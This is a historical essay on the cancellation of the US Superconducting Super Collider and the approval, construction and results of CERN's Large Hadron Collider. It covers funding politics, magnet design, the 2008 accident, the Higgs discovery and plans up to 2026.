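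The project's engineering went better than its accounting. As of May 1991, according to GAO's *Concerns About Developing and Producing Magnets for the Superconducting Super Collider* (1991), nobody had built or tested a full-size dipole of the then-current design. Fifteen months later, the laboratory successfully ran a string of five dipoles and a quadrupole, the basic unit of the ring. According to the 1994 chronology, which supporters of the field compiled, no technical obstacles remained when the project ended.

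### The partners who did not pay

The 1991 plan relied on $1.7 billion from other countries, but by the end of 1992 the Department of Energy had received about $15 million. India had pledged $50 million.

The department had asked for partners only after settling the design and the site. The day after Reagan's approval, his energy secretary, John Herrington, told reporters that the SSC would be "an American project" and that he would seek as much foreign money as possible. Other governments had little reason to pay for a machine meant to restore American leadership, and European governments were preparing their own collider at CERN. Webre had warned that the sums were larger than other countries' entire current budgets for particle physics.

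Many members of Congress did not want to share the benefits either. Hazel O'Leary, who became energy secretary in 1993, and Representative George Brown wrote after the cancellation that Congress had criticised the lack of foreign money but had never shown that it would share the jobs and technology with foreign contributors. Raddick reports that New York proposed a site along the Canadian border in 1987 and that the Energy Department did not seriously consider it.

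That left Japan, and in January 1993 the department told Congress that without a large Japanese contribution it could count on only $400 million from abroad. American delegations had been visiting Tokyo since 1984, during a long dispute over trade in cars and car parts. Japanese officials also doubted that Congress would keep paying for the SSC, while members of Congress were waiting for Japanese money before committing more US funds.

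George H. W. Bush could have tried to end this impasse when he visited Japan in January 1992. The Japanese expected him to ask Prime Minister Kiichi Miyazawa directly for a contribution to the Super Collider, and his advisers had suggested it, but he did not ask. Japan postponed its decision as Bush's chances of re-election faded.

Early in 1993 O'Leary circulated a draft letter for President Clinton to send, asking Miyazawa for $1 billion for the collider. The National Security Council objected strongly, because Miyazawa might conclude that Clinton cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. Clinton never sent the letter. Riordan found the White House memos about it in 2014.

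### The votes

The House voted 331 to 92 in favour of building the SSC in 1989, in its first vote after the department chose Texas. Support was therefore lost later than several accounts say, since they describe it as vanishing as soon as the other states could no longer win the project.

| Date | Chamber | To end the SSC | To continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | House | 92 | 331 |
| 1991 | House | 165 | 251 |
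| June 1992 | House | 232 | 181 |
| August 1992 | Senate | 32 | 62 |
| June 1993 | House | 280 | 150 |
| September 1993 | Senate | 42 | 57 |
| October 1993 | House | 282 | 143 |

In 1992 the Senate rescued the project, and Congress gave it about $100 million less than Bush had requested. In 1993 its supporters hoped for the same result. House and Senate negotiators had to agree on one bill, and House Speaker Thomas Foley kept opponents of the SSC out of the group. The negotiators then restored the project's full funding.

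This angered members who had voted to end the project by a wide margin four months earlier. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who led the opposition, told them that the issue was now whether a few negotiators could overrule the House. On 19 October the House rejected the bill by 282 to 143, the count in The Scientist's *Notebook*. APS gives 283 to 143 and dates the vote 27 October, but AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), published on 27 October, describes the decision as a week old. Boehlert and another opponent, Jim Slattery of Kansas, joined the final negotiations, and Congress ended the SSC on 21 October.

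By then the government and Texas had spent a little over $2 billion. Rezendes puts spending through September 1993 at $1.6 billion, apparently for the federal share alone. According to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994), the department accepted that Texas had contributed about $500 million.

Tunnelling had begun only in January 1993, and sources differ on how far it got. The official chronology gives 77,065 feet (23.5 km), or 27 per cent of the 87.1 km ring. APS gives 30 km, or 34 per cent. Even including the full length of the booster tunnels then finished or under way would not bring the total to 30 km. The more precise official figure is the better one, and it is almost the circumference of the LHC.

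About 2,000 people worked for the laboratory at the end, including more than 250 foreign scientists and engineers. A 1994 survey by the magazine Science found that about half of the SSC's scientists had left physics. A chemical manufacturer now uses the buildings, and the remaining tunnel collects rainwater.

### Why the House changed its mind

The rise in cost gave opponents their best argument, but it does not explain why votes shifted when they did. The official estimate was $8.25 billion when the House voted to keep the SSC in 1991. It was the same in June 1992, when 67 more members voted to end the project than had the year before. Raddick reported that Kirk told the panel that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still received the money to finish.

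Poor management also does little to explain the 1992 vote, because GAO did not report the overruns and the missing control system until February 1993. It probably mattered more in the 1993 vote. That June, John Dingell, who chaired the House committee investigating the SSC, ranked the project among the worst cases of contract mismanagement the committee had seen, and the department dismissed the universities' association as manager of construction.

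Between the votes of 1991 and 1992, the Soviet Union had also broken up, the economy had been through a recession, the federal deficit had become an election issue, and Bush had come home from Japan without a contribution to the collider. Their effects are hard to separate, but the deficit and the lack of foreign money came up most often in the debates. A spokesman for the laboratory conceded that it had become a symbol for cutting the deficit.

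The evidence for the Cold War's importance is less direct. Raddick, summarising the panel's reasons, writes that after the Cold War ended, Congress no longer paid for basic research to compete with the Soviet Union. That fits the general mood, but Reagan's officials had sold the SSC mainly as a way to beat Europe. The end of the Cold War may have hurt the SSC more by removing a reason for large technological projects in general, at a time when hoped-for defence savings were slow to appear.

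The 1992 election brought in many members who had promised to cut spending, and 81 of the 113 newcomers who voted opposed the SSC. Without the newcomers' votes, the House would still have rejected the project by about 200 to 110.

A comparison with the space station suggests how much jobs mattered. The station had many of the same troubles as the SSC and cost more, but AIP notes that it supported more jobs in more places. Even so, the House kept it by only one vote in June 1993, the day before voting to end the SSC.

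Physicists in other fields also spoke against the SSC. Webre had calculated that the collider would take about 13 per cent of federal spending on basic research in the physical sciences for five years, while particle physicists made up about 3 per cent of researchers in basic science. The Nobel laureate Philip Anderson, who studied solids and liquids, complained that the results of particle physics were almost irrelevant to the rest of science, though his own field did not get the collider's money after the cancellation.

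Riordan concludes that the SSC was too large and expensive for any one country, however rich, and that a smaller American machine would probably have survived. The first part is persuasive. Foreign partners would have reduced the cost to the government by up to $1.7 billion and made it harder for the United States to withdraw, as the treaty with France had done for Britain over Concorde. They would not have guaranteed the project's survival, since the United States had abruptly dropped or cut several international projects listed by O'Leary and Brown.

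CERN's plans also gave opponents of the SSC an alternative. In 1988 Webre had estimated that joining the European collider would cost the United States $600 million to $1 billion, and opponents kept asking why physicists did not do that. In 1993 they cited the rival project as a reason to stop, although CERN's member governments had not yet agreed to pay for it, whereas supporters of the American supersonic airliner had cited Concorde in 1971 as a reason to build.

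## How the Large Hadron Collider won approval, 1983 to 1996

When Congress cancelled the SSC in October 1993, CERN had been working on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for ten years. For much of that decade, the SSC was a good reason to doubt that European governments would pay for the LHC.

### A tunnel with room for protons

In the late 1970s CERN was planning the Large Electron-Positron collider (LEP), a 27 km ring that would make Z bosons in large numbers. John Adams, who had built CERN's first big proton accelerator, wrote in a notebook, probably in 1976, that any LEP tunnel should be wide enough to hold a proton machine later. Chris Llewellyn Smith, a British theorist who became CERN's director-general in 1994, recalled the note in an interview with Riordan, *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* (2010). Llewellyn Smith had argued at the time for the full 27 km because he did not expect CERN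 ever to dig a longer tunnel. Carlo Rubbia, who later did more than anyone to keep the LHC plan alive, was among those who wanted a much smaller ring just for Z bosons.

*The LHC Timeline* (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017) describes a separate fight over the width of the tunnel. Britain and other northern countries wanted it as narrow as possible to avoid endangering LEP. Luciano Maiani, the Italian physicist who succeeded Llewellyn Smith, suspects that they also wanted LEP to be CERN's last machine. A working group under another Italian, Antonino Zichichi, pressed for the widest tunnel possible. The compromise left room for one ring of superconducting magnets, although a proton collider normally needs two.

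### The American proposal and the first serious study

By Llewellyn Smith's account, CERN did no serious work on the proton ring until the summer of 1983, when the Wojcicki panel recommended an American collider of up to 40 TeV. CERN then set up a working group, and in March 1984 it held a workshop in Lausanne and Geneva on putting a proton collider in the LEP tunnel. Lyn Evans, who later led the LHC's construction, writes in CERN Courier's *Early days* (2008) that he and many others had begun designing the machine in 1981, so the engineers may have been further along than Llewellyn Smith, a theorist, knew. But Evans also accepts the Lausanne workshop as the starting point. Without the SSC, CERN would probably have begun its study a few years later, because it had only just started building LEP and would not finish until 1989.

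CERN also had a deadline. Physicists had founded the International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA) in the 1970s, partly to plan a shared world machine of about 20 TeV. In August 1983 its members reacted with much concern to the news that the United States meant to build such a machine as a national project, according to Bhat and Rubinstein's *The International Committee for Future Accelerators (ICFA)* (2018). They organised a seminar for May 1984 at KEK, the Japanese particle-physics laboratory, and CERN wanted something to show there.

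The Japanese physicists at the seminar were angry because they had expected a joint project. One of them, Masatoshi Koshiba, complained that the Americans were proposing something enormous with no new ideas in it. Wolfgang Panofsky of Stanford explained the American view to Llewellyn Smith. He thought foreign partners might triple the money, but friction between nations would reduce the gain to a doubling, and the United States could double its own budget without them.

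Llewellyn Smith found this hard to believe, because he had just come from the first meeting of a British inquiry into whether to leave CERN to save the subscription. Britain stayed, on condition that CERN cost less. The inquiry helps explain why Europe did not invite the Americans to join the LHC instead. Herwig Schopper, then CERN's director-general, said later that he could have made the offer if the CERN Council, where the member governments vote, had promised to build the LHC after LEP. He could not ask for that promise when the Council had only recently agreed to pay for LEP and Britain, one of its largest members, was thinking of leaving.

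### Planning against a larger machine

In the mid-1980s Rubbia suggested dropping LEP and going straight to the proton collider, but CERN refused. After becoming director-general in 1989, he kept pushing for the LHC as LEP's successor, and in 1990 about 500 physicists met in Aachen to make the scientific case. In December 1991 he persuaded the Council to declare the LHC the right machine for CERN's future and to ask for a complete proposal within two years. The declaration did not commit any government to paying for the collider. Europe was planning this rival even though the SSC was by then well under way in Texas.

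Some Europeans would have preferred to join the Americans. Maiani, citing Schopper's memoirs, reports that a European delegation to Washington learned it was expected to contribute between $100 million and $200 million to a project whose design was already settled, and declined.

Llewellyn Smith told Riordan that he had not believed CERN could build the LHC if the SSC went forward. When he reviewed the transcript before its publication in 2024, he added that he meant the period before the SSC's financial difficulties began in 1990. But by his own account, he still thought in March 1992 that the Council would turn down the LHC if the SSC looked secure. That month Schopper, driving him back from a workshop at Evian, persuaded him that the SSC would probably fail because its cost was rising too fast and Japan had not joined. Llewellyn Smith then agreed to stand for director-general. The House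 voted against the SSC for the first time that June.

Rubbia kept Europe's physicists behind the LHC partly by promising too much. In 1990 he said it could be running alongside LEP in 1997, and he later told the Council that it would cost about 1.9 billion Swiss francs. In May 1993 Giorgio Brianti, who led the design study, estimated 2.8 billion, nearly 50% more. Evans cut a couple of hundred million by redesigning the machine, for example by using ordinary magnets instead of superconducting ones in the lines that carry protons to the ring. Llewellyn Smith remembers presenting a figure of about 2.4 billion and attributing much of the remaining difference to inflation. The SSC's early estimates had also been too low, but CERN discovered its error before any government had voted money.

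### Trading energy for luminosity

Rubbia also needed a scientific answer to the objection that a 14 TeV machine was pointless beside a 40 TeV one. He proposed running the LHC at a much higher luminosity, because more collisions would include more of the rare ones between high-energy partons.

A worked example shows how far this goes. To make a particle of mass M, two partons must typically each carry a share x = M/E of their proton's energy, where E is the collision energy. A rough rule for the rate at which such particles appear is

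rate ∝ L × (1 − x)¹⁴ / (x M²)

where L is the luminosity. The factor 1/M² is there because heavier particles are harder to produce even when the partons have enough energy. The rest approximates how often two partons with share x meet, and it falls steeply as x grows. The real curves depend on which partons make the particle, so the results below could be wrong by a factor of a few.

The last column of the table uses the design luminosities, 10³³ for the SSC and 10³⁴ for the LHC.

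| Mass (TeV) | Parton share, LHC | Parton share, SSC | SSC's rate relative to LHC's at equal luminosity | LHC's rate relative to SSC's at design luminosities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7% | 2.5% | 6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 7.5% | 28 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 43% | 15% | 740 | 0.01 |

The LHC would produce about three times as many light Higgs bosons, at 0.125 TeV, as the SSC. It would still produce more at 0.8 TeV, roughly the heaviest Higgs boson that the theory allowed. It would make fewer than half as many 3 TeV particles as the SSC, and about one for every 74 at 6 TeV. To match the SSC at 6 TeV, the LHC would need 740 times the SSC's luminosity.

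Raising a collider's energy is a more efficient way to find heavier particles than increasing the number of collisions. By the same rule, finding particles of 6 TeV instead of 3 TeV without raising the LHC's energy takes about 700 times as many collisions. If the collision energy doubles along with the mass, x stays the same and four times as many are enough.

Maiani's recollection of Rubbia's argument supports this. A proton collider can normally find new particles, made in pairs, with masses up to about a quarter of its beam energy, which gives 5 TeV for the SSC and 1.75 TeV for the LHC. Increasing the LHC's luminosity a hundredfold would raise its limit to between 2.5 and 3 TeV, closing less than half of the gap. Maiani also remembers the SSC's luminosity as 10³², a tenth of the design value, so his comparison is too favourable to the LHC. He did not find the argument entirely convincing,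 because the Americans could have raised the SSC's luminosity later, whereas CERN could not easily have raised the LHC's energy.

The extra collisions also make the experiments harder. At a luminosity of 10³⁴ the LHC produces roughly a billion proton collisions a second, with twenty or more at once each time two bunches cross. Detectors have to pick out the interesting one and survive the radiation. Llewellyn Smith recalls that SSC physicists thought such experiments impossible. In 1984 Rubbia himself doubted that anyone could reach even 10³², because his own collider at CERN was still limited to 10²⁸. European laboratories then spent five or six years developing detectors that could work in these conditions.

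### Two beams in one magnet

LEP needed only one ring of magnets because electrons and positrons have opposite charges, so the same magnetic field bends them round the ring in opposite directions. Protons all have the same charge, so two proton beams travelling in opposite directions need opposite magnetic fields. The SSC's designers planned two separate rings, but the LEP tunnel had room for only one.

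Brianti's solution in 1985 was the *two-in-one* magnet, which holds two beam pipes side by side in the same iron casing and cooling system. Its coils make the field point up in one pipe and down in the other. Maiani dates the birth of the LHC to this design.

The magnets also had to be strong, since the LEP tunnel fixed the size of the ring. In *A bridge too far*, Riordan notes that in 1984 the Europeans thought 18 TeV achievable in that tunnel. That would have taken a field of nearly 11 tesla. The first long prototypes aimed at 9.5 tesla, and by early 1994 the designers had settled for 8.65, according to a caption in Schopper's article *All Eyes on Europe*. They had also widened the opening in the coils from 50 to 56 millimetres. The SSC's designers had widened their magnets too, but they had raised the budget to keep 40 TeV, while CERN had let its energy fall to 14 TeV.

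Italy's nuclear physics institute, INFN, supplied the first 10-metre prototype magnet. A caption written within weeks of the delivery dates its arrival at CERN to 1 February 1994. Maiani remembers it arriving at the end of the year, just before the Council voted, and making a strong impression. The caption is better evidence for the date, and the test results may have been what impressed the Council. The magnets reached 8.73 tesla in 1994, just above the field they needed (Nellist 2024, *LEP to the LHC*). This result mattered most for Germany, which was resisting approval. Maiani guesses that Germany resisted partly because Björn Wiik, head of the German laboratory DESY, did not believe two-in-one magnets would work.

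### After October 1993

Congress cancelled the SSC two months before the Council received the full LHC proposal. Maiani, a member of Italy's delegation, remembers several governments asking why they should pay for the LHC if the Americans had given up. The question was reasonable, because fear of falling behind the United States had been one reason to fund a European collider, and Congress had now decided that the richest country in the world could do without one. Rubbia left office at the end of the year without winning approval for the LHC.

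The cancellation had obvious advantages for physicists. Schopper wrote early in 1994 that it had silenced critics who called the two colliders an unreasonable competition, and that Europe could now talk to the United States and Japan about a shared programme. He admitted that the LHC's higher collision rates would only partly make up for its lower energy. Within days of the vote in Congress, many physicists had asked ICFA to act, and it issued a statement urging the CERN Council to find a way to bring non-member countries into the LHC.

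In December 1993 the Council confirmed the LHC as CERN's next project but put off the decision to build it. At its meeting the following June, Germany and Britain were not ready to approve construction. Baroness Blatch, a British education minister, explained why to the House of Lords (Hansard, *HL Deb 18 July 1994*). Both countries wanted an extra payment from France and Switzerland, CERN's host countries. Britain also disliked the voting rules, under which ten small members that together paid 8 per cent of the budget could approve a spending increase. She did not mention the SSC as a reason for hesitating. Asked about American money, she said the SSC's cancellation had strengthened the case for collaboration.

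Governments may have argued differently in private, where Maiani heard them. Still, the Council approved the proposal only a year after receiving it, and the dispute over who should pay took up much of that year. Any delay that the American exit caused was therefore short.

### Two-thirds of the magnets

Llewellyn Smith and Evans broke the deadlock by offering a cheaper machine. *Meeting an Unprecedented Challenge* (Foà, 1995), written by CERN's research director, describes the plan. The ring would consist of repeating sections with three dipole magnets each, and CERN would at first install only two of the three. The LHC would start at 10 TeV in 2004, and CERN would add the missing magnets and reach 14 TeV in 2008. Two-thirds of the magnets at their normal field would support only about 9.3 TeV, so the first stage assumed that they could run about 7 per cent above that field. If countries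 outside CERN contributed enough by 1997, the Council would consider building the whole machine by 2004.

The Council approved this version in December 1994, on strict terms. It froze CERN's budget for three years with no allowance for inflation, and set the allowance at only 1 per cent a year after that. CERN expected to shrink its staff from 3,000 to 2,300 within ten years. The host countries agreed to pay about 200 million Swiss francs extra. Future financial decisions would need the support of a majority of members who together paid at least 70 per cent of the budget, so Germany, which paid 22.5 per cent, could block a decision with the help of another large contributor.

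Almost nobody at CERN wanted to build the LHC in two stages. To install the remaining 400 or so dipoles in the second stage, engineers would have had to warm up the ring, open it and cool it down again. Evans, writing in CERN Courier, calls the plan "a terrible thing to do", and Maiani says many people doubted it could work because the cooling system was so complicated. But it was a clever negotiating move, because governments could vote for a smaller bill while CERN looked for the rest of the money elsewhere.

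### Money from outside Europe

Laboratories customarily did not charge visiting physicists for using their accelerators, and ICFA had made this a guideline in 1980. CERN now wanted outsiders to help pay for building an accelerator. *Particle Physics in International Collaboration* attributes this change to tight budgets and to an imbalance in the number of particle physicists crossing the Atlantic each way. The model was HERA, the collider that Germany had built in Hamburg. Germany had announced that it would go ahead, then invited others to contribute parts, and Italy had supplied 3 km of superconducting magnets.

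Japan was the obvious country to ask for money. Llewellyn Smith believes it never meant to pay for the SSC. Japan's science adviser, Wataru Mori, told him that when the Americans requested $2 billion, the prime minister asked Mori to consult the country's scientists. Mori replied that they would say no, so the prime minister told him to ask them very slowly. Burton Richter, who ran the Stanford accelerator laboratory, disagreed and thought Japan might have given $1 billion. The Japanese still resented their treatment in 1984, but Llewellyn Smith found them easier to deal with than he had feared. By Maiani's figures, they gave the LHC 300 million Swiss francs. They suggested that CERN spend the money in Japan, where companies won orders for superconducting cable.

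The American contribution to the LHC resulted directly from the SSC's cancellation. In 1994 a panel chaired by Sidney Drell found that the plan for financing particle physics still contained money intended for the SSC, and recommended spending it on the LHC. More than 500 American physicists had already signed up for LHC experiments. Llewellyn Smith asked Washington for $1 billion, and when officials called that outrageous he reminded them that they had asked Japan for $2 billion on behalf of about a hundred physicists. He got about half. According to Maiani, $200 million of the $500 million total was for the machine itself, including focusing magnets that Fermilab could build with facilities set up for the SSC's magnets. The rest went to the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS.

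Smaller contributors joined too. India had worked on detectors before, but according to *Story of a journey* (2010) this was the first time it had helped build an accelerator abroad. As part of Russia's share, an institute in Novosibirsk made the magnets for the lines feeding the ring. Evans had chosen ordinary magnets for these lines to save money.

American participation also raised the cost. Llewellyn Smith says the underground halls for the experiments cost so much more than planned partly because CERN had estimated their cost before the Americans arrived, when it expected simpler detectors.

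### The cuts of 1996

In the summer of 1996 Germany, short of money after reunification, announced that it wanted to cut its contribution to CERN by 8.5 per cent for two years and 9.3 per cent after that. Britain asked for a cheaper LHC. Italy and others replied that any reduction must apply to every member, not just Germany. In December the Council approved the full 14 TeV machine in a single stage and cut CERN's budget at the same meeting. Llewellyn Smith accepted the cut on the grounds that CERN could make it up from later savings. In return, Evans notes, the Council relaxed the limits on borrowing.

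Maiani estimates that the European governments' cut came to between 600 million and 700 million Swiss francs over the construction period, almost a quarter of the machine's estimated cost. Riordan gives that cost as 2.8 billion francs, or $2.3 billion, in 1996. At that exchange rate, the American share of the machine was worth about 240 million francs, and Japan was contributing 300 million. The European governments had therefore cut at least as much as the 540 million francs that the two countries were adding. The Americans complained because CERN had told them that their money would improve the project, not reduce what members paid. CERN's staff also protested.

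How much the SSC's cancellation helped the LHC's finances depends on what Germany and Britain would have done without the outside money. If they cut their contributions only because others were paying, it helped little. The German cuts applied to all research projects and followed from reunification, which suggests that most of them would have come anyway. In that case, American and Japanese money kept the LHC from falling back to the two-stage plan, which would have reached full energy four years later. Japan might well have given CERN something even if the SSC had survived, but the United States is very unlikely to have paid for both.

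The 1996 approval depended on commitments from abroad, and AIP's *The Life of the LHC and the Death of the SSC* lists Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and the United States among their sources. The American promise was not yet binding in 1996. Maiani, then president of the Council, signed the agreement in Washington on 8 December 1997, four years after Congress had ended the SSC. The United States had spent $2 billion on the SSC in Texas. It joined the LHC for about $500 million, less than Webre had estimated in 1988.

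## What the Large Hadron Collider reached and when, 1997 to 2026

When Maiani signed the agreement with the United States in December 1997, CERN expected to start the LHC in 2005. After missing several start dates, CERN first sent protons round the ring in September 2008. The experiments began their main programme in March 2010, at half the design energy.

| Year of forecast | Expected start | Why CERN missed it |
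|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1997 | No government had agreed to pay |
| Early 1990s | 2002 | Approval took until December 1994 |
| 1994 | 2004, at 10 TeV | The Council replaced the two-stage plan |
| 1996 | 2005, at 14 TeV | Costs rose while the budget fell |
| 2001 | 2007 | Installation ran late and a magnet support broke |
| 2007 | 2008 | An electrical fault wrecked part of the ring |

Rubbia's 1990 forecast was therefore 13 years too early. Eight of those years were already in the schedule when the Council approved the full machine in 1996, so construction problems account for only the last five.

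### Building the ring

CERN first had to remove LEP, the electron-positron collider that occupied the tunnel. In the autumn of 2000, physicists working on LEP saw a few collisions that looked like a Higgs boson of about 0.115 TeV, and they asked for another year of running. Maiani, by then director-general, refused because it would have delayed the LHC, and he closed LEP that November. Another year would not have found the Higgs boson. LEP could make one only together with a Z boson, which takes about 0.216 TeV at the Higgs boson's actual mass, and LEP's highest energy was 0.209 TeV.

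The new ring needed 1,232 dipole magnets, each 15 metres long and weighing 35 tonnes. European companies assembled them from superconducting cable and other parts that CERN supplied. Workers lowered the first into the tunnel in March 2005 and the last in April 2007. In March 2007 the support of a focusing magnet from Fermilab, part of the American contribution, broke in a pressure test. Designers had made the support thin to keep heat out, and four engineering reviews had missed a simple imbalance of forces. Engineers had to strengthen all eight magnet assemblies of that type.

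The project had run short of money well before then. The Council had approved about 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator and 210 million for CERN's part of the experiments. In 2001 a review found that the accelerator would cost some 480 million francs (18 per cent) more, and the experiments 50 million more. The superconducting magnets accounted for 180 million of the increase.

Governments cut CERN's budget in 1996 by more than the collider's total overrun, and CERN had no reserve when costs rose. It reduced its other research, borrowed 300 million euros from the European Investment Bank and delayed the collider's start from 2005 to 2007.

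The accelerator cost about 4.6 billion francs, or $4.4 billion at the exchange rate of early 2010, and CERN spent another 1.16 billion francs on the experiments. Comparing the 4.6 billion with the original 2.6 billion overstates the overrun, because the later figure includes some research and testing and about 0.9 billion for CERN's own staff, which the original left out. Without the staff, the rise is about 40 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

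Even the final figure leaves out much of what a new laboratory would have had to buy. CERN had already paid for the tunnel, as part of LEP, and for the older accelerators that feed protons into the ring. Universities and funding agencies around the world paid for most of the detectors. The SSC's $11 billion had to cover all of these. The two totals are therefore a poor guide to which machine was better value, though they show how much CERN saved by reusing what it had.

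### The accident of September 2008

On 10 September 2008 CERN's operators steered a beam around the full ring in one direction and then the other. Nine days later, a joint between two magnets failed while engineers were raising the current in the last of the ring's eight sectors.

The magnets in a sector are wired in series, and solder joins the superconducting cable of each one to the next. There are about 10,000 such joints in the ring. A good one has a resistance of about 0.3 billionths of an ohm. The faulty one had about 200 billionths, and the current had reached 8,700 amperes:

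heat = current² × resistance = 8,700² × 0.0000002 ≈ 15 watts

That is less than most light bulbs use, but a good joint gives off only a few hundredths of a watt, and this one sat in helium at 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. The cable warmed until it stopped superconducting, a change engineers call a *quench*. Its resistance then jumped, the joint melted, and the current formed an electric arc across the gap, which burned through the wall of the helium vessel.

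The magnets in that sector held roughly 600 million joules of energy, equivalent to about 140 kg of TNT. Six tonnes of helium escaped, and the gas expanded faster than the relief valves could release it. The pressure damaged 53 magnets, tearing some from their mountings. Soot and debris got into the beam pipe. Repairs took 14 months.

CERN's engineers then found that other joints might not be safe at full current. They decided to run at half the design energy until they could open the ring and rebuild the joints, a job they finished in 2014.

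On 30 November 2009 the LHC reached 1.18 TeV per beam, breaking the energy record held by Fermilab's Tevatron, which collided protons with antiprotons at up to 0.98 TeV per beam. The United States had kept the record for collision energy for 16 years after Congress cancelled the SSC, with a machine from the 1980s. On 30 March 2010 the LHC collided protons at a combined energy of 7 TeV.

| Years | Collision energy | Share of the SSC's 40 TeV |
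|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | 7 TeV | 18% |
| 2012 | 8 TeV | 20% |
| 2015–2018 | 13 TeV | 33% |
| 2022–2026 | 13.6 TeV | 34% |

The LHC has never run at its design energy of 14 TeV. At high current, tiny movements of the cable inside a magnet release enough heat to cause a quench. Each quench lets the coils settle a little, so engineers provoke quenches deliberately, a process called *training*, and the magnet can then carry more current. Training went slowly in 2014 and 2015, and CERN settled for 6.5 TeV per beam (13 TeV in total) to avoid losing more time. Luminosity, however, reached its design value in June 2016 and twice that in 2017.

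### A Higgs boson at half the design energy

On 4 July 2012 the teams running the ATLAS and CMS detectors announced that they had found a new particle with the properties expected of the Higgs boson. They had used only collisions at 7 and 8 TeV.

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, so physicists look for what it turns into. Two of its decays are rare but easy to measure. About one Higgs boson in 440 becomes two photons, and about one in 8,000 becomes two Z bosons that then turn into four electrons or muons (heavier relatives of the electron). The detectors catch all of these products, so physicists can use their energies and directions to calculate the mass of the particle that made them. A new particle appears as a bump in the number of events around one mass, above a smooth background. Decays to a pair of W bosons are far more common, but they produce neutrinos, which escape undetected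 and make the mass harder to measure precisely.

Physicists measure the amount of collision data in *inverse femtobarns*, and at these energies one inverse femtobarn is roughly 70 trillion proton collisions. ATLAS used 4.8 inverse femtobarns at 7 TeV and 5.8 at 8 TeV, and CMS used 5.1 and 5.3. More than 200,000 Higgs bosons had formed inside each detector, or one in every few billion collisions. About 500 of those would have decayed into two photons, and fewer than 30 into four electrons or muons. ATLAS selected 13 of these four-particle events near the Higgs boson's mass, where other processes should have produced about five.

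In papers published that September, the ATLAS team gave a mass of 0.126 TeV and the CMS team 0.1253 TeV, each with an uncertainty of about half a per cent. The significance was 5.9 standard deviations for ATLAS and 5.0 for CMS. Particle physicists require five to claim a discovery, because the chance that the background alone would produce a signal that strong is then only about one in 3.5 million. Two days before the announcement, physicists at Fermilab had reported an excess of only about three standard deviations at a similar mass in the Tevatron's data. Fermilab had shut the Tevatron down the previous autumn.

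The LHC could discover the Higgs boson at about half its design energy because the particle is so light. At 8 TeV, the collider produced Higgs bosons at about 40 per cent of the rate expected at 14 TeV for the same luminosity. The discovery took about a tenth of the data that the LHC would collect in one year at its design luminosity.

CERN was only partly lucky that the Higgs boson was light, because the LHC would have found a standard one at any mass, even at little more than half its design energy. In 2015 the CMS team published a search of the data from 2011 and 2012 that ruled out a heavier Higgs boson of the standard kind at every mass from 0.145 to 1 TeV. The top of that range is above the theory's upper limit. A mass of 0.2 TeV would even have been easier to detect than the actual one, because decays to Z bosons are much more common there.

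CERN was lucky that a Higgs boson existed. In 1990 physicists could not rule out that some other mechanism gave particles their mass, one in which W bosons began to interact strongly with each other and new, heavy particles appeared only at 2 TeV or more. In that case the LHC might have produced only faint hints, and the SSC would have had a great advantage. Evidence for a light Higgs boson built up later in the 1990s, from precise measurements at LEP and from the mass of the top quark, which physicists at Fermilab discovered in 1995.

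### What the SSC would have covered

The LHC has reached a collision energy 26.4 TeV below what was planned for the SSC, but physicists care about how heavy a particle each machine could have found.

According to CERN, the LHC's physicists have discovered more than 85 hadrons, which are composite particles made of quarks, in addition to the Higgs boson. They have found no elementary particle outside the standard model. For each hypothetical particle in the table, their searches have set a mass limit below which it would have shown up. These limits come from about 140 inverse femtobarns of data collected at 13 TeV between 2015 and 2018.

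The last column estimates the mass at which the SSC would have produced as many particles as the LHC did at its own limit. The estimate uses the rough rule given earlier for production rates and assumes that the SSC had run for ten years at its design luminosity, which would have yielded about 100 inverse femtobarns.

| Hypothetical particle | LHC excludes masses below | SSC could have excluded masses below |
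|---|---|---|
| Heavier copy of the Z boson | 5.1 TeV | about 12 TeV |
| Heavier copy of the W boson | 6.0 TeV | about 15 TeV |
| Gluino, the gluon's partner in the theory of supersymmetry | 2.3 TeV | about 5 TeV |

The LHC has covered a little under half of the mass range that the SSC would have reached. As the limits above show, Webre's 1988 figures for the two machines' usable energy underestimated how heavy a new particle each could find, but their ratio was about right.

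The SSC would have overtaken the LHC quickly. By the same rule, it could have searched for a heavier Z boson up to about 9 TeV after one year at its design luminosity. The upgraded LHC would reach just under 7 TeV with more than 20 times the data behind the limits in the table. The detector teams project about 6.5 TeV for the upgrade, so the rule somewhat overestimates the reach. The SSC estimate also assumes that the machine would have worked as designed, and the LHC took six years from its first high-energy collisions to reach its design luminosity.

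Nobody knows whether the unexplored range contains new particles. The discovery of the Higgs boson removed the old argument that something new had to appear at little more than 1 TeV, and no similar argument now points to a particular energy. Physics lost a great deal by relying on the smaller LHC if there is even one new particle between about 5 and 15 TeV, but little if there is none, since the SSC would then have found a Higgs boson and set stronger limits.

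### More collisions, but not more energy

On 29 June 2026 CERN switched the LHC off for four years to rebuild it as the High-Luminosity LHC. Engineers will replace 1.2 km of the ring, mainly near the two largest detectors, with new equipment, including stronger focusing magnets, to squeeze the beams more tightly where they cross. CERN plans to restart the collider in 2030 and collect about ten times as much data as the original design called for. The collision energy will stay at or just below 14 TeV.

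The United States contributed 80 million francs towards the new magnets, according to Swissinfo's *Le pari à 15 milliards du CERN dans un monde incertain*. The roughly 2,000 American researchers at CERN are its largest national group, although the United States is not a member.

Britain is a CERN member, but its research funding agency, UKRI, decided to withdraw support for the upgrade of LHCb, a smaller LHC experiment that studies the difference between matter and antimatter. In November the Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined other scientists in condemning the decision, as Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026) reported.

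### The Future Circular Collider

CERN wants to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider (FCC), in a new 91 km tunnel under France and Switzerland. The CERN Council made it the preferred next project at a meeting in Budapest on 22 May 2026. Mark Thomson, CERN's director-general, told reporters there that the final decision would come in 2028 at the earliest, according to Portfolio's *Budapesten jelentették be, hogy új tudományos szupereszközt építenének* (2026).

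The first machine in the tunnel would cost about 15 billion francs, and Swissinfo's breakdown shows that some of the funding is not yet secured.

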